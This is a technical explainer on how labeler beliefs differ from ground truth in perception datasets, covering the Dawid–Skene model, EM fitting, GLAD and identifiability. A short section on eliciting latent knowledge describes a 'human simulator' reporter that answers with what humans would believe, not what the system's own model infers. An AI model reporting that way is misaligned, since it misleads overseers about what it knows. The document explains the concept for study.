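# Label models that separate what annotators believe from what is true in training perception systems

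## What a perception label records

A perception system turns sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about its surroundings, such as where the road runs, which objects are cars, and whether anyone is near the vehicle's path. Most such systems learn from labels. A labeler, who may be a person or, increasingly, another AI model, attaches an answer to each example, and training adjusts the system until its outputs match those answers. Each label records what the labeler judged from a limited view in limited time, so some labels are wrong, although engineers often call them "ground truth". When labelers make the same kind of mistake regularly, the system can learn it.

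Label models are statistical tools that treat the true class of each example as hidden and estimate it from error-prone labels. They go back to a model of labeler error that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. How much a label model can recover depends on whether the labels record the world or what labelers think about it.

### From the world to the dataset

Labeling involves four variables. The state, Y, is what the label is supposed to record, such as whether a person is standing behind a van. The view, V, is what the labeler is shown, often a single still image. The belief, B, is what the labeler thinks the state is, based on the view and anything else they know. The label, L, is the answer recorded in the dataset. These form a chain, Y → V → B → L, and an error can occur at any one step even when the others are sound.

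Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists in automated driving for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* and collected many kinds of annotation failure. Unsynchronised sensors put the same object in different places, so even a perfect labeler starts from a faulty view. Tired labelers confuse a van with a truck even when they can see it clearly, so the error arises between what they see and what they believe. Some interviewees described cases in which nobody had decided what to enter, such as whether a pedestrian on a scooter counts as relevant. In these cases, the labeler may understand the scene and still enter a label that the dataset's users will misread.

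The labeling form can also influence the answer. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabeled four well-known image datasets, showing annotators a proposed class for each object, and then repeated a small part of the work without proposals. For kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the proposed class received 16.8 percentage points more of the vote when annotators saw the proposal. There was no such effect in KITTI, a driving dataset. The comparison doesn't show whether the proposal changed what people thought or only what they clicked.

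### A person behind a van

Suppose a driving system must tell whether a person is near the car's path. A person is present in 30% of frames. In a fifth of those, a parked van hides the person in the still image that labelers see. Labelers believe what the image shows, but each misreports that belief 10% of the time, independently of the others. The network trained on their labels receives the image and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The lidar data shows the hidden person.

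| Kind of frame | Share of frames | State | Labeler's belief | Probability of the label "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in plain sight | 24% | person | person | 0.9 |
| Person hidden in the image | 6% | person | no person | 0.1 |
| Nobody there | 70% | no person | no person | 0.1 |

The set-up simplifies real conditions. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes videos from the robotaxi company Waymo in which lidar detected people about to enter the road whom the cameras had missed. But lidar also has limits. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) recounts how a young pedestrian came out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica. The car detected the pedestrian only as they began to emerge, braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and still made contact. It is also realistic that labelers work without the lidar. *R-LiViT*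 (2025) presents a dataset from roadside sensors in which the camera images and lidar scans were labeled independently, because boxes projected from one onto the other are inaccurate.

On average, one labeler will mark 292 of 1,000 frames as containing a person: 216 with the person in plain sight, 6 with the person hidden and 70 with nobody there. The true number is 300, so the overall rate looks almost exactly right, although 148 labels are wrong. Of those, 94 are slips, and the other 54 accurately report the labeler's false belief that nobody is there. The 6 correct labels on hidden-person frames are also slips, because the labeler believed those frames were empty. With enough labelers per frame, a majority vote would remove nearly all the slips and leave all 60 hidden people unmarked.

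### Two kinds of blind spot

The hidden person is a shared blind spot, a case where all labelers tend to make the same mistake for the same reason. Here, they make it because their view lacks the needed information. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call this problem "impossibility" and distinguish it from error, where an annotator fails to follow the instructions. The labelers in the example are not careless. Of the 760 frames with no visible person, 700 are empty, so "no person" is correct about 92% of the time.

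In a blind spot of attention or knowledge, the information is in the view, but labelers overlook it or do not know what it means. More time, better training or a second pass can help with these, but not with a person the image does not show. When Penquitt and colleagues had annotators go over KITTI in repeated passes and mark everything visible, the number of labeled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. That increase overstates the original labelers' carelessness, because KITTI deliberately leaves some regions unlabeled as "don't care" areas, and most of the additions are small or uncertain. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall with a label probability of 0.8 or more, only 961 were missing from the original labels. However, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier check of part of KITTI, found 228 pedestrians with no label, compared with 896 that the original labelers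 had marked.

The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (2024), which introduces a dataset of such scenes, counts a pedestrian as fully occluded when less than a quarter of the body is visible. A shoe visible under a van is evidence of a pedestrian to a labeler who looks long enough, but most labelers would probably miss it.

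Agreement between labelers does not expose either kind. In the running example, two labelers agree on a hidden-person frame 82% of the time (both report "no person" in 81% of cases and both slip in 1%), the same rate as on every other frame. Harvey and colleagues found that annotation teams still rely mainly on agreement to judge quality, partly because it is easy to compute and reviewers expect it.

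### Whether there is a fact to record

The chain begins with a state, which some labeling tasks may not have. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks such as object recognition, where we can reasonably assume one truth that all annotators approximate, from tasks such as judging offensiveness, where each annotator may have a defensible truth of their own. In one of the paper's illustrations, one annotator twice labels the sentence "You're being ridiculous" as offensive, another twice labels it as inoffensive, and each stands by the answer on later review. An extra sensor could show that an annotator is mistaken about the person behind the van, but it could not show that either of these annotators is mistaken about the sentence.

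Even when the truth depends on the annotator, what annotators believe is distinct from how reliably they express it, and Chew and colleagues model the two with separate terms. In their test data, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled answers without knowing who had given which. They sometimes rejected their own answers, so a label can misreport a belief even when no outside fact could refute that belief.

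Their treatment of factual tasks has a weakness that matters for perception. In the case study, the consensus label is the shared truth and an error is any departure from it, so labelers who all miss the hidden person have made no error by that measure.

Perception tasks are mostly factual, but whether an object is "near the car's path" is a question of fact only once "near" is defined, perhaps as a distance in metres. Harvey and colleagues call this kind of missing definition "ambiguity", and better instructions can resolve it.

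### What training fits

In ordinary supervised training the network receives an input x, here the image together with the lidar, and gives out a probability q(L | x) for each possible label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label actually in the dataset. Averaged over endless data, it splits into two parts:

average loss = H(L | X) + average of KL( p(L | x) ‖ q(L | x) )

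H(L | X) is the uncertainty that remains in the labels once the input is known, and no network can reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the real frequencies of the labels, and it reaches zero only when q(L | x) = p(L | x). The state Y does not appear in the formula, so a perfectly trained network predicts how annotators label an input, whether or not those labels match Y.

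In the example, such a network gives "person" a probability of 0.9 when the person is in plain sight, 0.1 when the road is empty, and 0.1 when the van hides someone. Lidar does not change the last figure, because the labels for a given image do not vary with the lidar reading, so the best prediction of the label ignores it.

Modeling how labels are produced brings in the true class. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) gives the general form, a distribution P(L | x, Y) in which the label can depend on both the input and the true class. A common simplification is to assume that the label depends only on the true class, so that one table of error rates holds for all inputs. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how, under this assumption, multiplying the network's label probabilities by the inverse of that table gives the probabilities of the true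 classes. The running example breaks the assumption, since labelers miss 10% of people in plain sight and 90% of hidden ones. Correcting only for the 10% slip rate turns the network's 0.1 probability for "person" on a hidden-person frame into (0.1 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0. The correction removes the slips and recovers the labelers' belief, so the corrected output rules out a person even though one is hidden in the frame.

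Penquitt and colleagues found a similar effect in real detectors. They scored detectors trained on KITTI's original labels against both the original and the fuller set, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. On the fuller set, RT-DETR fell from 78.5 to 27.3, YOLOv8 from 74.7 to 26.7 and Faster R-CNN from 65.3 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not fitted to KITTI in the same way, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The fitted detectors had most likely learned what KITTI's labelers leave out. Some of those omissions follow the "don't care" convention and others are oversights, and the drop in score doesn't show how much each contributed.

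### Two ways to answer a question

A network might hold more information than its label predictions show. For example, if it also learned to forecast sensor readings, information about the person in the lidar data would help it do so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to extract such information with a reporter, the part of an AI system trained to answer questions about what is happening according to the system's internal model. It contrasts two reporters that training might produce.

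A human simulator outputs the answer a human would give after seeing the same observations. For a frame in which a person is hidden, it outputs "no person", because someone looking at the still image would conclude that no one is there.

A direct translator gives the answer that is true according to the system's own model of the world. For the same frame, its answer is "person" if the system has inferred from the lidar that someone is there.

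A reporter that says what is true and a human simulator, which says what labelers believe, give the same answers on frames where labelers believe the truth. They differ on the 6% of frames with a hidden person, where the labels match the human simulator's answers. This is relevant to which reporter training favours.

### When a planner depends on the answer

The difference matters for systems that plan over a symbolic world model, which is a list of readable facts, such as "the cabinet is open", and rules for how actions change them. People can inspect such a model and check a plan against it step by step. The model needs a source for its facts, however, and *STRIPS-WM* (2026) notes that methods for learning symbolic models typically assume inputs that already describe objects or states, rather than raw images.

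In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a household agent in which a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, explores a simulated home and records facts. A planner then produces only actions whose preconditions hold. The agent succeeded in more than 90% of tasks in two simulated environments, and the remaining failures came mainly from acquiring the facts. A plan is guaranteed to run in the environment only if the recorded facts are correct, and the formal rules cannot supply an object that the vision-language model missed.

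Keeping probabilities instead of firm facts helps with some of this. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a robot that must fetch a bowl from a closed cabinet. A planner that treats the vision-language model's output as fact keeps sending the robot to a bowl it cannot see. Their system prompts the model for the probability of each fact, accepts "insufficient evidence" as an output, and looks for a plan that works in a set of likely states whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. They caution that such models have mostly been trained on questions whose answers are in the image, so their probabilities for unseen things may be poor.

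A planner of this kind can also miss what the labelers missed. If the perception network from the running example gives "person near the path" a probability of 0.1, and the planner must cover 90% of the probability, it can plan only for an empty road. It will do so both on frames where the road is empty and on frames where the lidar shows someone behind the van. In the second case, an engineer who later reads the list of facts will find "no person near the path" stated clearly, even though it is false.

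## The Dawid–Skene model of labeler error

The standard model of labeler error comes from medicine. When several clinicians record the same fact about a patient, their entries often differ, and there may be no independent way to tell which is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented a way to estimate each clinician's error rates even when the patient's true response is unavailable, and applied it to ratings that several anaesthetists had given to the same patients. The mathematics is the same when labelers replace clinicians and images replace patients.

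Dawid and Skene's method estimates each item's true class and how often each labeler errs. It estimates them together because the true classes are needed to count a labeler's mistakes, and the error rates are needed to weigh the labels when inferring the true classes. Its only input is a table of who gave which label to which item, so it does not use the images themselves.

### Class prior, confusion matrices and independence

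Suppose labelers sort N items into K classes. Each item i, such as a camera frame, has a hidden class Zᵢ, and labeler j gives item i the label Lᵢⱼ. We use Z for the hidden class because it may differ from the state Y.

The class prior πₖ is the probability that an item belongs to class k. Each labeler j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the labeler answers l when the hidden class is k. In the running example of the person behind a van, measured against the actual state, a labeler reports "person" in 74% of frames that contain one (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and in 10% of empty frames, so the rows of that labeler's matrix are (0.74, 0.26) and (0.10, 0.90). Because each class has its own row, the matrix can describe a labeler who misses people far more often than they report people who aren't there.

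The remaining assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the hidden class is fixed, one labeler's answer carries no information about another's. *Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2020) describes this assumption as standard in the field. The paper also assumes that each labeler behaves the same way across the whole dataset, which the frames with a hidden person violate.

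With these assumptions, the probability of the whole label table is

likelihood = Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, Lᵢⱼ)

For each item, the inner product multiplies the probabilities of the labels it received, assuming its true class is k. The sum adds these products over all classes, weighting each by its prior probability, and the outer product multiplies the results across items. Fitting the model means finding the prior and the confusion matrices that maximize this likelihood.

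Each labeler's matrix has K(K − 1) free entries, since every row must add up to one. That is 2 entries for two classes and 90 for ten. *AGORA* (2026), which studies AI models that judge text on a rating scale, shows that a model with only K parameters per judge can reach the same accuracy from fewer items because it uses the order of the ratings, which Dawid–Skene ignores. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe three other variants that make the matrices easier to estimate. One treats all wrong answers within a row as equally likely, one gives every labeler the same matrix, and an intermediate one lets the matrices differ but estimates each one partly from the others.

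### When two labelers outvote a better one

Suppose first that the error rates are known. Labeler A is right 95% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and the two classes are equally likely. A says "person", while B and C say "no person".

If a person is there, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If nobody is there, the probability of the same three labels is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The ratio is about 8.4 to 1 in favour of "person", or a probability of 0.89. Odds give the same ratio: A's vote counts 0.95/0.05 = 19 for "person" and the other two each count 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 against, so the result is 19/(1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 8.4. It would take eight labelers like B and C, all disagreeing with A, to outweigh A's vote.

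The class prior is one more factor in the odds. If only 5% of frames contained a person, the odds would be 8.4 × 5/95, or about 0.44 to 1, and "no person" would be the better answer. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) traces this weighting to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1981 and shows that no rule makes fewer errors on average, provided the error rates and the prior are known. In practice, both have to be estimated from the labels.

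### Fitting by expectation-maximization

Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating each item's true class and estimating each annotator's error rates, because each estimate depends on the other. It usually starts by assigning each item a provisional class by majority vote.

The M-step re-estimates the parameters from the current class probabilities qᵢ(k), which at the start are simply 1 for the majority's class and 0 for the rest:

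πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(k)

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over items that j labeled l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all items that j labeled)

These are ordinary proportions, except that a frame with a 0.7 probability of containing a person counts as 0.7 of a person frame and 0.3 of an empty frame.

The E-step then recomputes each item's class probabilities with Bayes' rule, exactly as in the outvoting example:

qᵢ(k) = πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, Lᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ Πⱼ θⱼ(m, Lᵢⱼ)

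The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Nothing in the updates depends on whether the labelers are people or AI models.

As a numerical example of one round of EM, suppose A, B and C label 200 frames, half of which contain a person. The table shows how many times each combination of labels would occur on average if their accuracies were 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6, respectively. EM receives only the first two columns.

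| Labels from A, B, C | Frames | Majority vote | Probability of "person" after one round | Probability of "person" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person, person, person | 35 | person | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| person, person, none | 24 | person | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| person, none, person | 24 | person | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| person, none, none | 17 | none | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| none, person, person | 17 | person | 0.67 | 0.11 |
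| none, person, none | 24 | none | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| none, none, person | 24 | none | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| none, none, none | 35 | none | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Majority vote puts 100 frames in the class "person", so the first M-step sets that class's prior to 0.5. Of those 100 frames, A called 83 "person" (35 + 24 + 24), and B and C each called 76 "person" (35 + 24 + 17). The "none" frames mirror these counts, so the estimated accuracies are 0.83 for A and 0.76 for B and C. The estimates for B and C are too high because each annotator's own label is one of the three votes that set the reference label.

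In the fourth row, only A labels "person". The E-step gives "person" a weight of 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0239 and "none" a weight of 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.0491, so the probability of "person" is 0.0239/(0.0239 + 0.0491) = 0.33. The majority label, "none", is still more probable after one round, but by a smaller margin, and those 17 frames now count partly in A's favour. The probability of "person" reaches 0.43 in the second round and passes one half in the fifth. If the rounds continue, the accuracies settle at 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and it converges slowly on this small table.

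The pattern of agreement among the annotators makes this possible. B and C agree on 52% of the frames, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, whereas each agrees with A on 59%. The best explanation within the model is that A's labels track something that B's and C's track only weakly.

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. It can get stuck this way when an entry in a labeler's matrix is zero. If a labeler never says "none" on any frame that starts out as "person", the first M-step sets the entry for saying "none" when the truth is "person" to exactly zero, and no later round can raise it. A common remedy is to add imaginary past labels to the counts. The software from Pullin and colleagues adds the equivalent of eight per class for each labeler, 60% of them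 correct.

EM's starting point also matters because swapping the names of the two classes throughout the model leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting from majority vote normally selects the version in which labelers are mostly right. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, note that the swapped version becomes likely only when more than half of the labels are wrong. Another option is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Traganitis and Giannakis recommend starting from spectral methods, which estimate the confusion matrices directly from how often pairs and triples of labelers give each combination of answers. They also prove bounds on the remaining error of a Bayesian relative of EM when it starts close enough to the right parameters.

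### Adding item difficulty

A single confusion matrix per labeler implies that all items of a class are equally hard, so a pedestrian in full daylight and one at the edge of a dark frame get the same error rates. The main early extension, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009 under the name GLAD, gives each item a difficulty of its own. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, write its central formula as

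P(labeler j is right on item i) = σ(αⱼ βᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here αⱼ is the labeler's ability and βᵢ, which is always positive, is the item's easiness. A labeler with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1 and 60% of the time on one with easiness 0.2. As easiness approaches zero, the labeler's accuracy approaches 50%. EM can fit this model too, but the M-step needs a numerical search because counting no longer gives the best abilities and easiness values.

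With two equally likely classes, an item's difficulty does not directly affect which answer wins. Each vote contributes αⱼβᵢ to the log-odds, and all votes on an item share the same βᵢ, so greater difficulty only makes the result less certain. Difficulty can affect the winner indirectly, because an error on a hard item lowers a labeler's estimated ability less than an error on an easy one.

GLAD models item difficulty but drops the confusion matrix. Singer and colleagues prove that it makes a labeler equally accurate on both classes for a given item, so it cannot represent someone who misses people but rarely marks one who isn't there. With more than two classes, it also treats all wrong answers as equally likely, which *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) considers usually unrealistic. A labeler who mislabels a van will write "truck" more often than "tree". Singer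 and colleagues' own model has separate ability and difficulty values for each class. In tests on 33 datasets, it consistently found the largest share of the rarest class.

A more serious limitation for perception is that GLAD can represent frames so hard that labelers can only guess, but not frames that reliably mislead otherwise good labelers. Under GLAD, a labeler with positive ability is right at least half the time, however hard the item. In the running example, every labeler is right on only 10% of the frames with a hidden person. Negative ability could produce that figure, but GLAD gives each labeler a single ability for all frames, so the same labeler would also be mostly wrong on the easy ones.

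### Comparison with majority voting

Wullschleger and colleagues ran all three methods on six datasets that have both ordinary labels and trusted answers. The scores below are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 falls when a method misses members of a class or wrongly includes other items in it.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim (look-alike animals) | 15 | 5.0 | 81.15 | 84.29 | 82.36 |
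| MusicGenres (audio clips) | 10 | 4.2 | 69.35 | 77.14 | 78.75 |
| SentimentPolarity (film reviews) | 2 | 5.6 | 88.91 | 91.51 | 91.75 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 2 | 10.0 | 91.67 | 92.91 | 92.64 |
| CIFAR10H (small photographs) | 10 | 51.4 | 99.25 | 99.29 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR10N (small photographs) | 10 | 3.0 | 91.16 | 90.79 | 91.17 |

Dawid–Skene clearly beats majority vote on the first three datasets. On RTE and CIFAR10H the difference is within the margin of error, and on CIFAR10N the model does slightly worse. It also beats GLAD on Dopanim, which was designed around species that people regularly mistake for one another. That result is consistent with how the models differ, since a confusion matrix can record which species a labeler confuses, while GLAD's single ability score can't.

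The shortage of labels per person explains only part of the pattern. In CIFAR10N, each labeler gave about 200 labels, from which the model must estimate 90 error probabilities. But the model gained almost eight points in MusicGenres, where labelers gave only 67 labels on average. The two datasets differ more in how much accuracy varies between labelers, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points in MusicGenres and 6 in CIFAR10N. When labelers are similar, weighting their votes equally is already close to right, and estimating a separate matrix for each person mostly adds noise. In CIFAR10H, 51 labels per photograph leave almost no errors to correct.

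Purificato and colleagues consider two classes and labelers who all share one error rate, which is below one half and the same for both classes. Majority vote then matches the best possible rule on every item if and only if each class's share of the data is larger than the error rate. The condition fails, for example, when the error rate is 30% and one class covers 20% of items. If two of three labelers vote for the rare class, the odds in its favor are only (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.58, so the common class is still more likely to be correct. On simulated data of this kind, majority vote got 78.6% of items right, Dawid–Skene 80.2% and the best possible rule 84.1%.

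The gains are larger when some labelers are bad. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated five expert labelers, five mediocre ones and two at or below chance, with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote. Without the two worst labelers, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. When labelers missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, the advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. This condition resembles pedestrian labeling, but the simulated labelers erred independently, as the model assumes, and real labelers may not.

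The same simulation included a simpler rule from a production system, which raised a labeler's weight by a fixed step each time the labeler agreed with the consensus, up to a cap. It did little better than majority vote because the weights of expert and mediocre labelers both rose to the cap. Weights help when they reflect the odds that a labeler is right, and a running tally of agreement does not measure those odds.

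There are still good reasons to use majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses it to combine labels from eleven language models. The paper cites earlier studies in which majority vote beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate labelers, because the more complex models fitted noise.

Some published comparisons need careful reading, however. Purificato and colleagues report that Dawid–Skene got 50.2% right on the film reviews and 10.3% on the music clips, no better than guessing among two and ten classes. The table above shows scores of 91.51 and 77.14 on what appear to be the same data, with the same numbers of items and labelers and nearly the same results for majority vote. The difference between F1 and accuracy cannot explain such a gap. More likely, Purificato and colleagues ran the method incorrectly.

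### What "truth" means inside the model

All of these tests checked the result against trusted answers. The model has no access to those answers, and "true class" has a narrower meaning within it. Pullin and colleagues use "true" category and latent (unobserved) class for the same variable. They aim to estimate the true class only as far as it is "meaningful and well-defined". They also set the number of latent classes equal to the number of possible labels, so that each class can be named after a label.

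The Dawid–Skene model treats the true label as a variable Z with K possible values, given which the labelers' answers are independent of one another. The likelihood uses only those answers, not the image, sensor checks or any other information about the world. Any variable that explains the agreement between labelers in this way fits the data perfectly. Whether only one such variable exists is a separate mathematical question.

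The Dawid–Skene model assumes that labelers share one hidden class per item. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) drops this assumption. In its model, each item has a distribution over labels. Each worker draws a subjective label from that distribution and reports it with some error. This model is better suited to judging whether a sentence is offensive than to judging whether someone is behind a van.

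In the running example, the labelers' belief is the variable that meets the definition. They share the same belief about each frame and misreport it independently 10% of the time, so their labels are independent given the belief. The labels are not independent given the state, because each labeler reports a person in 74% of the frames that contain one, and two labelers both do so in 65% of those frames rather than the 55% expected under independence. With enough labels and a sensible initialization, Dawid–Skene will therefore estimate that the class "person" makes up 24% of frames instead of 30%. It will also estimate that every labeler finds 90% of people, when they find 74%.

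## When labels alone determine the hidden class

In the running example, the labelers' belief explains the labels exactly. If another variable explained them just as well, with a different class prior and different error rates, EM might return either one, and more labels would not show which was the belief. A model is identifiable when this cannot happen. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) defines a model as identifiable if only one set of parameters could have produced the exact distribution of the observed data.

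Estimation is the separate question of how close a finite dataset brings us to those parameters. Hanada and Futami (2026) address identification first in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, because computation cannot recover information missing from the data.

### Counting equations and unknowns

With two classes, each labeler has an unknown hit rate (how often they mark "person" when the hidden class is "person") and an unknown false-alarm rate (how often they mark "person" when it is not). The share of items whose hidden class is "person" is also unknown. J labelers can produce 2^J combinations of labels, and the frequencies of these combinations add up to one, so the data provide 2^J − 1 independent numbers.

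| Labelers | Numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Two labelers are therefore too few, as a family of cases from Hanada and Futami shows. Suppose the classes are equally common and two labelers agree on "person" in 31% of items, agree on "no person" in another 31%, and disagree on the rest, with each labeler saying "person" in half of the disagreements. Those figures would result if the labelers were right 70% and 80% of the time, but also if they were right 65% and 90% of the time.

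Two labelers can be enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of people and each labeler has the same error rates in both groups. Each group then supplies three numbers, giving six in total for six unknowns: four error rates and two shares. Hui and Walter introduced this design for medical tests in 1980. Hanada and Futami form the groups from a network's score for each image, so their method uses the images as well as the labels.

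Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues describe an example from Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no labels per item. The data supply 15 numbers for 14 unknowns, but the model's possible distributions vary in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit the same data.

### Solving for three labelers

For two classes and three labelers, the seven equations have an explicit solution. The version here follows *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014).

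Code the hidden class Z as +1 for "person" and −1 for "no person", and code the labels the same way. Let μ be the average of Z, so that μ = −0.6 means that 20% of items are in the class "person". Let bⱼ be labeler j's hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. It measures how strongly the labels respond to the class, from 0 for a labeler who ignores it to 1 for one who is always right. Each label's deviation from its average then splits into two parts:

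Lⱼ − mean(Lⱼ) = bⱼ (Z − μ) + noiseⱼ

Under conditional independence, the noise terms of different labelers are uncorrelated. When we multiply the deviations of two labelers and average over items, every term with noise in it vanishes. What remains is bᵢbⱼ times the variance of Z, which for a variable that is +1 or −1 equals 1 − μ²:

Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) = bᵢ bⱼ (1 − μ²)

Taking the ratio of two covariances cancels the unknown factor. For labelers A, B and C, Cov(A, C)/Cov(B, C) = b_A/b_B, so we can measure how responsive A is relative to B without using any true labels. The individual values of b_A and b_B still depend on μ.

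The third central moment T, the average product of all three deviations, supplies μ:

T = −2μ (1 − μ²) b_A b_B b_C

When people are rare, the labelers' joint swings towards "person" are rare but large, which makes T positive. Dividing T by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes the b's, if they are all positive:

s = T / √(Cov(A, B) · Cov(A, C) · Cov(B, C)) = −2μ / √(1 − μ²), so μ = −s / √(4 + s²)

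As a numerical check, suppose 20% of frames are in the class "person". A has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, B has 0.8 and 0.2, and C has 0.7 and 0.2. The expected counts for 1,000 frames are as follows.

| Labels from A, B, C | Frames |
|---|---|
| person, person, person | 104 |
| person, person, none | 56 |
| person, none, person | 38 |
| person, none, none | 62 |
| none, person, person | 40 |
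| none, person, none | 120 |
| none, none, person | 118 |
| none, none, none | 462 |

These counts alone give average labels of −0.48 for A, −0.36 for B and −0.40 for C. The covariances are 0.3072 for A and B, 0.256 for A and C, and 0.192 for B and C, and T is 0.18432. Dividing T by the square root of the product of the covariances, 0.12288, gives s = 1.5. Then μ = −1.5/√6.25 = −0.6, which corresponds to the correct share of 20%.

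Dividing √(0.3072 × 0.256/0.192) = 0.64 by √(1 − μ²) = 0.8 gives A's responsiveness, b_A = 0.8. The same steps give 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. Each annotator's average label then lets us find the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately. C's average label is −0.40 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.4 on frames with a person, giving a hit rate of 0.7, and −0.40 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.6 on frames without one, giving a false-alarm rate of 0.2.

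Without T, the answer would not be unique, because any share of people from about 16% to 40% fits all the averages and covariances in this example. At about 16%, A detects every person, while at about 40% it detects only 65% of them but never raises a false alarm. Only the three-way pattern of agreement shows that the share is 20%.

The errors in all these estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. Jaffe and colleagues point out that μ could not be estimated at a faster rate even if the true classes were known. The errors can still be large, because the formulas divide by covariances that are tiny when a labeler barely responds to the class. If b_C were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the covariance of A and C would be about 0.026, roughly the sampling error to expect from 1,000 frames. If b_C were zero, C would contribute nothing, leaving only two useful labelers.

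### Which class is which

The 1,000 frames also fit a second solution, in which 80% of frames belong to the class "person" and A marks only 10% of them, while marking 90% of the rest. This is the first solution with the class names swapped, which reverses the sign of μ and of every b but leaves the covariances and T unchanged. With K classes there are K! ways to assign the names, or six for three classes, and no number of labels is enough to determine which is correct.

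Deciding which hidden class is which requires an assumption from outside the data. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the labelers do better than chance. Hanada and Futami need only one labeler known to do so, because the signs of the covariances between labelers show which of the others respond in the same direction.

"Beating chance" here means b > 0, not being right more than half the time. A labeler who never marks a person is right on 80% of these frames but has b = 0. The labelers in the running example miss most hidden people but still satisfy the assumption.

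If a single labeler tends to give the opposite of the true class, their labels covary negatively with everyone else's. A majority who do this can't be detected from the labels, because their labels look just like those of a good majority with the class names swapped.

### More than two classes

For more classes, the central result is a theorem that Kruskal published in the 1970s about three-way tables of numbers. Allman and colleagues apply it to hidden-class models. The Kruskal rank of a labeler's confusion matrix is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If every class occurs, and if the ranks for three labelers satisfy

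I_A + I_B + I_C ≥ 2K + 2

then the distribution of their labels determines the class prior and all three confusion matrices, up to the names of the classes. Three labelers whose K rows are all linearly independent have ranks that add up to 3K, which is enough for any number of classes from two upwards.

Suppose the classes are car, van and truck, so the ranks must add up to at least 8. If labelers A, B and C can each tell all three classes apart, their ranks add up to 9. If C instead uses the same mix of labels for vans and trucks, two of C's rows are identical and C's rank drops to 1, which lowers the total to 7. Only A and B can then separate vans from trucks, and two labelers are generally too few. If none of the three can tell vans from trucks, the data determine only the combined share of the two.

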